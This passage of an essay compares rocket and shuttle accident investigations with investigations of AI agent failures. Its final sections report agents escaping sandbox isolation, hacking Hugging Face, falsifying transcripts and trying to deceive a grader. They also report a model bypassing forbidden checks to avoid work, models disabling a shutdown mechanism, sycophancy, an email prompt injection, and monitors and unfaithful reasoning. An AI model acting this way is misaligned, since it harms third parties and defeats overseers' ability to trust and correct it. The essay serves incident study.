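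A strain gauge on each rail could have shown in 2009 that a rail had not broken as it should, and Orbital would then have had little reason to concentrate on the gas generator. No sensor on the rocket could have detected that the certificates were forged. Uncovering that scheme took years of ground tests by NASA and an investigation by its inspector general and the Justice Department.

### Mars Observer switches off its radio

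Investigators cannot recover a spacecraft that fails near another planet, so they depend almost entirely on telemetry. On 21 August 1993 NASA's Mars Observer was three days from entering orbit around Mars. Before the engine burn that would slow it down, it had to pressurise its propellant tanks by firing small explosive charges to open valves. Engineers feared that the shock might damage delicate tubes in the radio transmitter, so the spacecraft switched the transmitter off first, as planned. It was supposed to switch the transmitter back on afterwards, but NASA received no further signal.

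An investigation board led by Timothy Coffey of the Naval Research Laboratory considered about 60 scenarios. In the one it judged most probable, small amounts of oxidiser (the chemical that burns the fuel) began seeping past valves into the pipes that pressurised the fuel tank months before the loss. When the valves opened, helium would have pushed the oxidiser into fuel. The two ignite on contact, and the reaction could have burst a pipe. Escaping helium and fuel would then have set the spacecraft spinning. The spin would have put its computer into an emergency mode that cancelled the remaining commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on.

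The board also could not exclude a short circuit in the power supply, a faulty pressure regulator that burst a tank, or a piece of an explosive valve that shot out and hit something vital. Any of these would have silenced the spacecraft, as would the failure the board favoured, so the silence did not make one more likely than another. The board had to rank them by engineering plausibility. Engineers tried to reproduce the favoured failure and could not, but too little was known about the amount of oxidiser and where it had collected for that result to rule out the explanation.

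To protect the radio from a known danger, Mars Observer's designers gave up all the data from one of the riskiest steps since launch. The missing data would have mattered little if the valves and pipes had worked. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has since used the loss of the spacecraft as an analogy for the difficulty of making AI safe.

### A silent descent

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It was not designed to transmit during its descent, and controllers received no signal after its expected landing. They therefore had no telemetry to show whether it had burnt up, lost its parachute or crashed on its final approach.

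The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, set up a review board that found a probable cause in the lander's design. Each of the three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, so that the computer could shut off the engines on landing. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and tests on similar hardware showed that the jolt could trigger the sensors. The software stored any such false signal. At 40 metres, when the computer began to use the sensors, it would have treated the stored signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines.

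The consequences are easy to work out. The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped. Gravity on Mars is 3.7 metres per second squared, so its speed at the ground would have been

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

or about 80 kilometres an hour, around nine times the planned landing speed.

This explanation is better supported than the one for Mars Observer, because tests reproduced the false signal and the fault was visible in the software. If the lander descended to 40 metres and a leg sensor behaved as it had in the tests, the engines would have stopped. Nobody knows whether it got that far. An earlier failure, such as a parachute that did not open, would have destroyed the lander before the software error mattered.

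The boards that reviewed the loss of Mars Polar Lander criticised the lack of a radio link during descent and called for later landers to have one. The twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, sent simple radio tones on the way down so that engineers could follow each step. Phoenix, which landed in 2008, also transmitted during its descent. It reused the lost lander's sister craft, which NASA had built for a cancelled mission. Its engineers corrected the leg sensor problem and found other faults in the design that could also have caused a crash. They did this without any data from the lost mission, but they couldn't say which fault had destroyed it.

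### Missing data and other obstacles

None of these investigators had wreckage, so the cases cannot show how much of the difficulty came from poor telemetry alone. Wreckage can make up for ambiguous data, as the recovered H-II engine did in Japan. If a ship had recovered the Taurus fairing, an unbroken rail would probably have been obvious, and a laboratory could have tested the rail's metal.

The choice of cases also exaggerates the effect. People remember Mars Observer partly because nobody established why it failed. Failures with poor telemetry attract less attention when the cause was obvious or engineers quickly found it on an identical vehicle in the factory.

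NASA did not publish the full report of either board that investigated the Taurus failures, because the reports contained company secrets and information covered by arms export rules. Builders of other rockets with similar joints had only the short public summaries, unless NASA or Orbital told them more.

Money and scientific priorities also determined which satellite NASA replaced. It replaced OCO and not Glory, although it knew more about why Glory had failed. Scientific American reported soon after Glory's 2011 launch that the agency had found funding for a second OCO but had no plans for a second Glory. According to Universe Today, NASA had intended to launch the new OCO on another Taurus but moved it to a Delta II after Glory was lost. The new satellite reached orbit in 2014.

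Orbital's other rockets also kept flying while the cause was unknown. Engineers had first developed the base ring joint for its small Pegasus rocket, which launched NASA's NuSTAR telescope in June 2012. NASA (2013) lists the fairing as one of two issues that had delayed that launch by almost three months. The Taurus returned in October 2017 under a new name, Minotaur-C, and its fairing separated, although The Space Review's *Launch failures* treats Glory as the rocket's effective end. By then the government had barred Sapa from federal contracts for two years, though NASA had not yet publicly named Sapa's aluminium as the cause.

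## Failures that were well recorded and still repeated or misread

One extra pressure sensor let Glory's investigators identify the part of the fairing that had failed, but the two shuttle accidents are evidence that recording more does not always teach engineers more. They had seen burnt O-rings on boosters from earlier flights and missing foam in pictures of earlier launches, and had known about both problems for years before either one killed a crew.

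### Burnt rings on recovered boosters

The shuttle's boosters parachuted into the sea, and NASA recovered them for reuse. Engineers from Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, could therefore take the joints apart after a flight and inspect the O-rings.

Thiokol had found a weakness in the joint before the shuttle flew. In 1977 its engineers filled a booster casing with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the pressure to squeeze the metal on either side of the O-rings together, but the gap opened by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 millimetres), a lot for rings only 0.28 inches thick. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol doubted that this would cause serious trouble and scheduled no further tests of it. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch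 chief signed and sent to a superior in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either.

Hot gas first burnt an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. The burn was 0.053 inches deep, about a fifth of the ring's thickness, and no later flight produced a deeper one in a joint between booster segments. Nobody reported the burn to the top-level review before the next launch or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

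When rings burnt again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held about three times the pressure inside a booster. Managers accepted the difference as a safety margin, although it was only about the thickness of a sheet of paper. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote that "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong." The engineers had designed the joint on the assumption that hot gas would never touch the rings. The burns showed that they did not fully understand the joint, so their calculated maximum deserved little trust.

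In December 1982 NASA stopped listing the second O-ring in each joint as a reliable backup, because the gap in the joint could open and leave the ring loose. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived that requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Even so, managers at Thiokol and Marshall kept treating the second ring as a backup in most circumstances, and some documents kept the old classification for years.

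### The flights missing from the chart

In January 1985 a shuttle launched from Florida after a once-in-a-century cold spell. The air had warmed to 66°F by launch, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation*, an account of the engineers' dispute, but the Rogers Commission puts the joints at 53°F. Gas got past the first O-ring in two segment joints, and in one of them it heated the second O-ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, suspected that the cold had stiffened the rubber.

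On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about whether to fly. They compared the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage. Counting only damage in the joints between segments, the type that later failed, there were seven, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, all much warmer than the forecast for the morning. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest had two affected joints, so the comparison seemed to show no clear pattern.

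The seven temperatures cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely, because that depends on how many flights at each temperature had no damage. The Commission's table lists 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with a damaged segment joint |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. This somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the line between the coldest flights and the rest was chosen after looking at the data. The Rogers Commission printed the chart of damaged flights alongside the chart of all flights.

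The Commission made a similar comparison in its findings, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Every launch below 61°F had damaged rings, compared with four of the 21 at 61°F or above. The 21 seem to include the shuttle's fourth flight, whose rings are in an unknown category because its boosters sank.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis of the 23 flights. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses their introduction to warn students against judging a trend from part of the data. Their method, logistic regression, assumes that the chance of damage, p, varies smoothly with the temperature, t:

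ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

Fitting this model to the number of damaged joints on each flight gives a of about 5.1 and b of about −0.116. Each segment joint then has a 14 per cent chance of damage at 60°F and an 82 per cent chance at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints. A damaged ring does not usually destroy the shuttle, because the joint may still seal. The three statisticians estimated that the probability of a catastrophic segment joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and at least 2 per cent at 60°F.

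These estimates extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. The statisticians also knew to investigate temperature because the accident had already happened. Engineers at the time also suspected the leak test, in which technicians pumped air between a joint's two rings. In early 1984, technicians raised the usual test pressure from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200. Thiokol thought the air might be blowing holes in the protective putty, and that these holes then focused hot gas on the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a segment joint. The Commission wrote that more than half of the flights after the change did, although its own table shows six out of 15.

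All four cold flights came after the test pressure was raised, so either cold or pressure could explain their damage. Comparing only the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure separates the two explanations. All four cold flights had damage, but only two of the 11 warm ones did. Higher test pressure may well have made the joints worse, but it can't explain that difference. All the data needed for this comparison was on file before Challenger's last launch.

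NASA's managers disliked such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything".

Thiokol's engineers reached the right conclusion without the statistics and advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, records the engineers' testimony that the joints had been discussed for years, especially how they behaved in cold weather. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision knew neither the recent history of the O-rings nor Thiokol's written advice against launching.

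If the 13 per cent estimate is roughly right, Challenger was likely to survive its launch. A successful launch at 31°F would have made the next cold launch look safer.

### Foam that had always come off

NASA originally required that the shuttle's external tank shed no debris that could endanger the flight. The orbiter's heat-resistant tiles and panels had to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table. The foam that hit Columbia in 2003 had more than two million times that energy.

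The tank shed debris, in breach of the rule, from the first flight in 1981, after which workers replaced more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found pictures of foam loss from 65 of the 79 missions that had usable images, or 82 per cent. It inferred from dents in the tiles that foam had come off on the other flights too.

The largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two wedges of foam shaped by hand where struts joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. The left ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to check, about 10 per cent. NASA missed two of these losses, in 1992 and 1994, until the Board had all the images reviewed in 2003.

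NASA had a procedure for such events. Officials could declare an "in-flight anomaly", which had to be resolved or shown not to be dangerous before the next launch. They did so for the first known loss of bipod foam, in June 1983. Managers closed the case by citing the repair of the damaged tiles, and the paperwork did not mention fixing the foam.

In 1992, a 26-inch piece of foam fell off the tank and left the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called such damage an "accepted flight risk", but the office responsible for the tank said it was not a safety issue. These labels contradict each other because NASA defined an accepted risk as a danger that engineers understand and consider tolerable, whereas something that is not a safety issue poses no threat. The Board found that managers came to use the two labels almost interchangeably.

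A much clearer warning had come in December 1988, when debris from the nose of a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. Robert Gibson, who commanded the flight, told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burnt through. Engineers replaced the material on the booster's nose and closed the case. The repair was reasonable, but it did not address what other debris could do.

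### What 112 safe landings proved

On 7 October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of the left bipod ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. It was about a fifth of the volume of the piece that later hit Columbia. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly. Managers declined, for the first time after a known bipod loss, and instead asked the tank's engineers to find the cause. The deadline for that work slipped until after Columbia's flight.

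At the review before the next launch, the tank's project manager argued that it was safe to fly because foam had never dangerously damaged the orbiter in 112 flights. He also wrongly said that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the same area would not shed foam again.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this estimate a sleight of hand. The office had counted only the flights after the previous loss it knew of, which left one loss in 61 flights, and had treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail. That gave one loss in 122 ramps, or about 0.8 per cent. But no right ramp had ever been seen to lose foam, and the left ramp had lost foam on seven of 72 flights, counting Columbia's last. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was nearly 19 per cent.

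The argument from 112 safe flights was also weak because, by the same calculation as for SpaceX's 700 helium loadings, the true risk of losing a shuttle to foam could still have been one in 38 per flight.

Most of those flights had lost only small pieces of foam, so they were weak evidence about large ones. Before Columbia there had been six known losses from the bipod ramp, including the two that nobody had noticed at the time. Surviving all six did not rule out a high risk, because even if each had carried a 39 per cent risk of destroying the orbiter, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all.

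The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this habit the "normalization of deviance". People break a design rule, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to treat breaking it as normal. NASA counted each safe landing as evidence that foam was harmless, even though foam had again hit the orbiter, which its designers had said must not happen.

Schedule pressure made the habit harder to break. NASA's leaders had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Treating foam as a serious problem could have delayed the flights that had to come before that launch.

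### Three requests for pictures

The day after Columbia's launch, the photo analysts who had spotted the foam strike asked a shuttle manager to obtain pictures of the wing from the military. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager phoned in a similar request on behalf of engineers assessing the damage. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who led the group with a colleague from the contractor, emailed the same request to his own department, asking "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

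Also on the sixth day, a NASA manager asked the Defense Department what getting pictures would involve. On the seventh day another manager asked the department to start planning, and it did. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and none did. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Ham never asked the group analysing the strike.

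Managers wanted proof of danger before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether there was any danger. The Board pointed out that requiring proof of danger reversed the usual rule that engineers had to prove a flight safe.

Managers gave other reasons against getting images. Turning Columbia to show a camera the wing would interrupt experiments, earlier pictures had been poor, and Ham said that nothing could be done about damage anyway. But nobody in charge of the mission had the security clearance to know how good military images were. The Board later worked out a rescue plan that might have saved the crew, so Ham's claim was at least doubtful.

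The engineers also had calculations that predicted serious damage. Crater, the formula they used for tiles, predicted damage deeper than the tiles' thickness. A similar formula for the wing's carbon panels predicted that debris would break through if it hit at more than 15 degrees, and the one scenario with a strike on the panels had an angle of 21 degrees. The engineers discounted both results because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in earlier tests, and the panel formula relied on tests with ice, which is denser than foam. Discounting them might have been sensible for debris of the size tested, but the tile tests used pieces of three cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was 400 times larger.

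A pressure sensor in Columbia's left wing also registered a spike 81.9 seconds after liftoff, about when the foam hit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The fate of a wing shaped by politics*. The reading stayed on the onboard recorder for the whole mission.

The Board, quoted by Spaceflight Now, concluded that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". Better cameras at the launch site would have helped, since one of the cameras with a view of the strike was out of focus. But the managers already had enough information to justify asking for pictures.

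### Two Starships in seven weeks

Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket, sends back telemetry and live video for most of its flight. On its seventh test flight, on 16 January 2025, the upper stage caught fire near its engines and broke up late in its ascent burn. On the eighth, on 6 March, the upper stage lost several engines, tumbled and broke up at nearly the same point in the flight.

SpaceX blamed the January failure on vibration. The propulsion system shook several times harder in flight than in ground tests, and the strain caused propellant leaks, which fed fires in the space above the engines. The company test-fired the next upper stage for a minute to reproduce the vibration, then changed the fuel pipes, the propellant temperature and the thrust. It also added vents and a nitrogen system to keep leaked propellant from burning.

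SpaceX gave a different cause for the March failure. A part had failed in one of the central engines, and fuel and oxygen had mixed where they should not have and ignited. SpaceX said that the two failures were distinct and that its January repairs had worked as designed before the engine failed. Telemetry and video can support this, because they show where a fire started and whether the earlier vibration returned, but outsiders have only the company's summary.

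Whether the March failure repeated January's depends partly on how broadly one describes the cause. Different parts failed, but in both cases propellant burned where there should have been none, at the engine end of the stage. After each failure, SpaceX added a nitrogen system and pointed to a new engine that would have fewer joints to leak. Fixing the exact fault from January would not have prevented the one in March, but a broader effort to prevent leaks and fires might have.

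In May 2025 Starship's ninth flight completed its ascent burn but then lost control after a leak. SpaceX traced the leak to a part in the fuel tank's pressurisation system and reproduced the failure on the ground. In June another upper stage exploded on a test stand, and the company blamed a damaged pressure vessel in the nose. The flights in August and October met their main goals. SpaceX seems to have learned from each failure, although it lost four upper stages in six months to four different faults.

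### Five conditions for learning

Engineers who want to learn from a failure need to satisfy five separate conditions.

| Condition | A case where it did not hold |
|---|---|
| Someone measured the relevant quantity | No sensor recorded the gas pressure that was supposed to push OCO's fairing apart |
| The data survived | CRS-7's last readings were still in the flight computer when the stage broke up |
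| Someone looked at the data | Two bipod foam losses went unnoticed on film for about a decade |
| Someone read the data correctly | The participants in the Challenger teleconference left out the undamaged flights |
| Someone with authority acted on the finding | Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers who wanted to delay the launch |

Extra sensors help with the first condition, and better radio links and recorders help with the second. These improvements do little for the other three, which more data can make harder to meet. Engineers can more easily overlook something among 3,000 channels, and after 112 safe flights they have more reason to think they already know the answer.

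The conditions are not strictly necessary, because engineers can sometimes repair every fault they suspect without learning which one caused the failure, as Phoenix's engineers did.

After an accident, the last three conditions become much easier to meet. An investigation board can order people to look, bring in outsiders to check the interpretation and make its findings hard to ignore. The Rogers Commission found the temperature effect in records that NASA and Thiokol already had, and the Columbia Board found the two missed foam losses in old pictures. Before an accident, the same work competes with the launch schedule, and the people responsible for it are often the ones who approved the previous flight.

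Meeting all five conditions still protects a team only from the failure it has studied. After losing an upper stage in January 2025, SpaceX had the measurements, reproduced the vibration and changed the hardware. Seven weeks after that loss, it lost the next upper stage to an engine part that had caused no trouble in the January flight.

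## What investigators of AI failures have to work with: transcripts and written reasoning

A rocket's telemetry covers only what engineers chose to measure. An AI agent works by reading and writing text, so its developer can save almost all of its input and output. Even so, a complete record of the hypothetical agent's actions would not establish why it deleted the log file.

### What an agent leaves behind

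An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. A long run may repeat this loop thousands of times, and the transcript is the accumulated text.

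In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapted methods from aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's error back to the management decisions that made it likely. They sort the causes of agent failures into three groups. System factors are choices the developer made, such as the training data or the system prompt. Contextual factors are the circumstances of one run, such as a vague request or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misreading a file. The term covers only errors visible in the agent's behaviour and does not imply that an AI system thinks like a person.

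The table condenses their list of the information that bears on each group.

| Kind of information | Examples | Causes it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | User's request, web pages and files the agent read | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Chain of thought, actions, times | All three |
| System documentation and access | Training records, lists of recent changes | System |
| System documentation and access | A working copy of the model and its settings | All three, by rerunning the incident |
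| Tool information | What each tool could do, its state, its errors | Contextual |

In the case of the deleted log, the agent might have described the file in its chain of thought as old debugging output. The developer's list of changes might show that the model had recently been trained on tidying tasks that rewarded leaving fewer files in a folder. The tool information might show that the file listing cut off long names, so the agent never saw the word "log".

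Transcripts are least useful for identifying system factors. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. The flattery was visible in the conversations, but according to Ezell and colleagues, the company had to look at its training for the cause. It suspected a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. On a fault tree these changes would sit under an AND gate, and nobody could find such a combination by reading one conversation.

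Outside investigators usually have much less evidence. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the assistant had mistaken the email's hidden commands for its user's, or had recognized the difference and obeyed anyway. The two faults need different fixes. The assistant's reasoning might have shown which one occurred, but the advisories did not include it.

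Developers also delete transcripts, partly to protect their customers' privacy. When the paper came out, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers contracts under which they stored nothing. If an agent fails under such a contract, the developer has no transcript of the failure, just as investigators had no telemetry from the descent of Mars Polar Lander, whose designers gave it no means of transmitting then. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as handling users' money.

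### One action, several reasons

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating the behaviour of AI models, separates two explanations for a harmful action. The action is misalignment if the system knew it went against the user's intent, and a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have other explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers found that the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they clarified this, the behaviour disappeared.

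The essay chose its ten cases to show that such explanations exist, so the cases don't show how often the explanations are right. In one case, which is hardly reassuring, the model took risks because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed them.

Investigators can test an explanation by working out what else it predicts and rerunning the model to check. In an example from the essay, researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a small programming job. Existing errors in the code blocked the last step. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the block in a way its instructions forbade, and it often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

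The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had wrongly concluded that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have advised the same when researchers described the situation as someone else's, but it never did so. The researchers then tested whether it would hide the shortcut by letting it choose between a narrow review that would miss the cheating and a broad one that would catch it. It did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was avoiding work but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they cautioned that it might have recognised the choice as a test.

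These reruns serve the same purpose as ground tests, and researchers can repeat them hundreds of times. Each rerun requires the message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent used live websites, investigators cannot recreate them exactly and may have to use another model to imitate the sites' replies.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 investigators had to explain the behaviour of more than a thousand agents at once. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got past both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July some of them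 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also let in three outsiders. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

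The two sides agreed on seven questions covering the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI could strike out any information that was not public, and limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they point out, none mattered to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also admit in a footnote that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

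### Two billion words

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of a message board where the agents had left one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were very long. If they averaged 1.5 million words, a figure assumed here for illustration, they would total about two billion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all. The text would also take up more than 20,000 times as much storage as the telemetry from the last 0.9 seconds of CRS-7, which would have come to roughly half a megabyte.

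The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model and one of the two that had taken part in the break-in. They call these agents "often-unreliable" and took some time to notice their errors. The agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made that agent's motives look better than they were. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read the material in six days.

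For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could not show how many agents had declined to take part, just as the chart of damaged flights in the Challenger teleconference left out the undamaged ones. For the third visit, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whatever they had done there. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack had quickly joined in.

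Tens of thousands of agents never found the board, and the set did not include their transcripts. OpenAI's figures allow a partial comparison. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these make up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved exercises are probably impossible, so agents were looking for other ways to pass. Hard exercises may also have kept agents running for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board.

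To check how complete the record was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not record times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events, as rocket engineers do when clocks are out of sync.

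Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the record.

### What the agents were after

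Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader for the exercises worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out the secret strings without solving the exercises, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and wrote that the grader would check their transcripts and reject a string they had obtained improperly. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not implemented this check.

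OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, while Redwood Research's summary lists finding solutions among the secondary motives. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer could stop theft by keeping answers out of reach, but that would not stop an agent from trying to deceive a grader. The investigators' account is better supported because it explains why agents kept going when they already had their answers.

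The chains of thought are also evidence about whether the agents had made a mistake. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway to help the group's project. By the essay's definition, that is misalignment. A researcher at OpenAI suggested that the agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions, because the company had trained its models to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigators could not pursue this, because the agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

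They also could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. Under the agreement, they could look for what NASA calls the proximate cause but not the root cause.

OpenAI looked for a root cause by searching the records of millions of training and test runs. It attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible exercises, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents. It also found that models had sometimes earned credit in training for getting round obstacles by unauthorised means, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Such credit is a plausible cause, but a behaviour may become more common during training for several reasons, and no outsider has checked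 the finding.

### The warnings before July

OpenAI's records had contained warnings for weeks. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the board's significance at the time.

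OpenAI has since expanded its use of reasoning monitors, AI systems that read agents' chains of thought and actions and flag suspicious ones. It states that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI revised the monitors after studying the incident, so they ought to catch this one, but it is harder to know whether they would catch the next. They must also raise few false alarms, since staff can follow up only a limited number.

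An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. So besides changing its monitors, OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Columbia's managers, by contrast, wanted proof of danger before they would ask for pictures of the wing.

### Asking for the model and its training data

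METR had asked for much broader inquiries soon after the break-in became public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every case of an agent acting against its users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already collected 44 such cases from four large developers in a report published in May 2026.

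Under the proposal, investigators could interview staff and run the models involved to see whether the models behave the same way in similar situations. They could also search the training data with AI classifiers to find how often similar behaviour had occurred and whether training had rewarded it.

For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without some of the data and see whether the behaviour goes away. If it does, that is much stronger evidence that the data caused it than a rising trend during training. If it does not, the data may still be part of the cause. Suppose two sets of exercises each taught a model to cheat, and either would have been enough. Removing one would leave the behaviour unchanged, and investigators might wrongly rule it out. They would have to remove the sets both separately and together. Testing every combination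 of three suspect sets would mean training seven models besides the original, which would be extremely expensive for the largest models. Smaller models would be cheaper, but like any test rig they might leave out something that mattered.

Critics objected that the terms at OpenAI fell far short of this. The investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased research system responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, and they did no ablation tests. To analyse the models' conduct, they had to rely on one of the models that had joined the attack. OpenAI could also edit what they published.

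Most of this is true, and the investigators reported the limits themselves. In OpenAI's defence, the company invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. It said its own researchers could not use the main model either. OpenAI had sensibly shut the model down by 25 July, four days before the first visit, because it was dangerous. The company still has the weights, so someone could rerun the model later under tighter security. Until then, investigators can read what the model wrote but cannot test their explanations on it.

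METR has better terms for its next inquiry. Anthropic has agreed to let it investigate four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

### Whether the written reasoning is accurate

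All these investigations depend heavily on the chain of thought. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict what they need to know about the agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues note that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is not always faithful. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found that an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat on a test before carrying it out, and that models could learn to hide the misbehaviour when developers penalised such thoughts in training. A developer that trains its models to write acceptable reasoning may therefore lose the evidence it would need after a failure.

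The three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) are the most detailed test yet of how far investigators can trust written reasoning. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake. The models often wrote that the systems they were attacking belonged to the simulation. Anthropic accepted these statements as sincere and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

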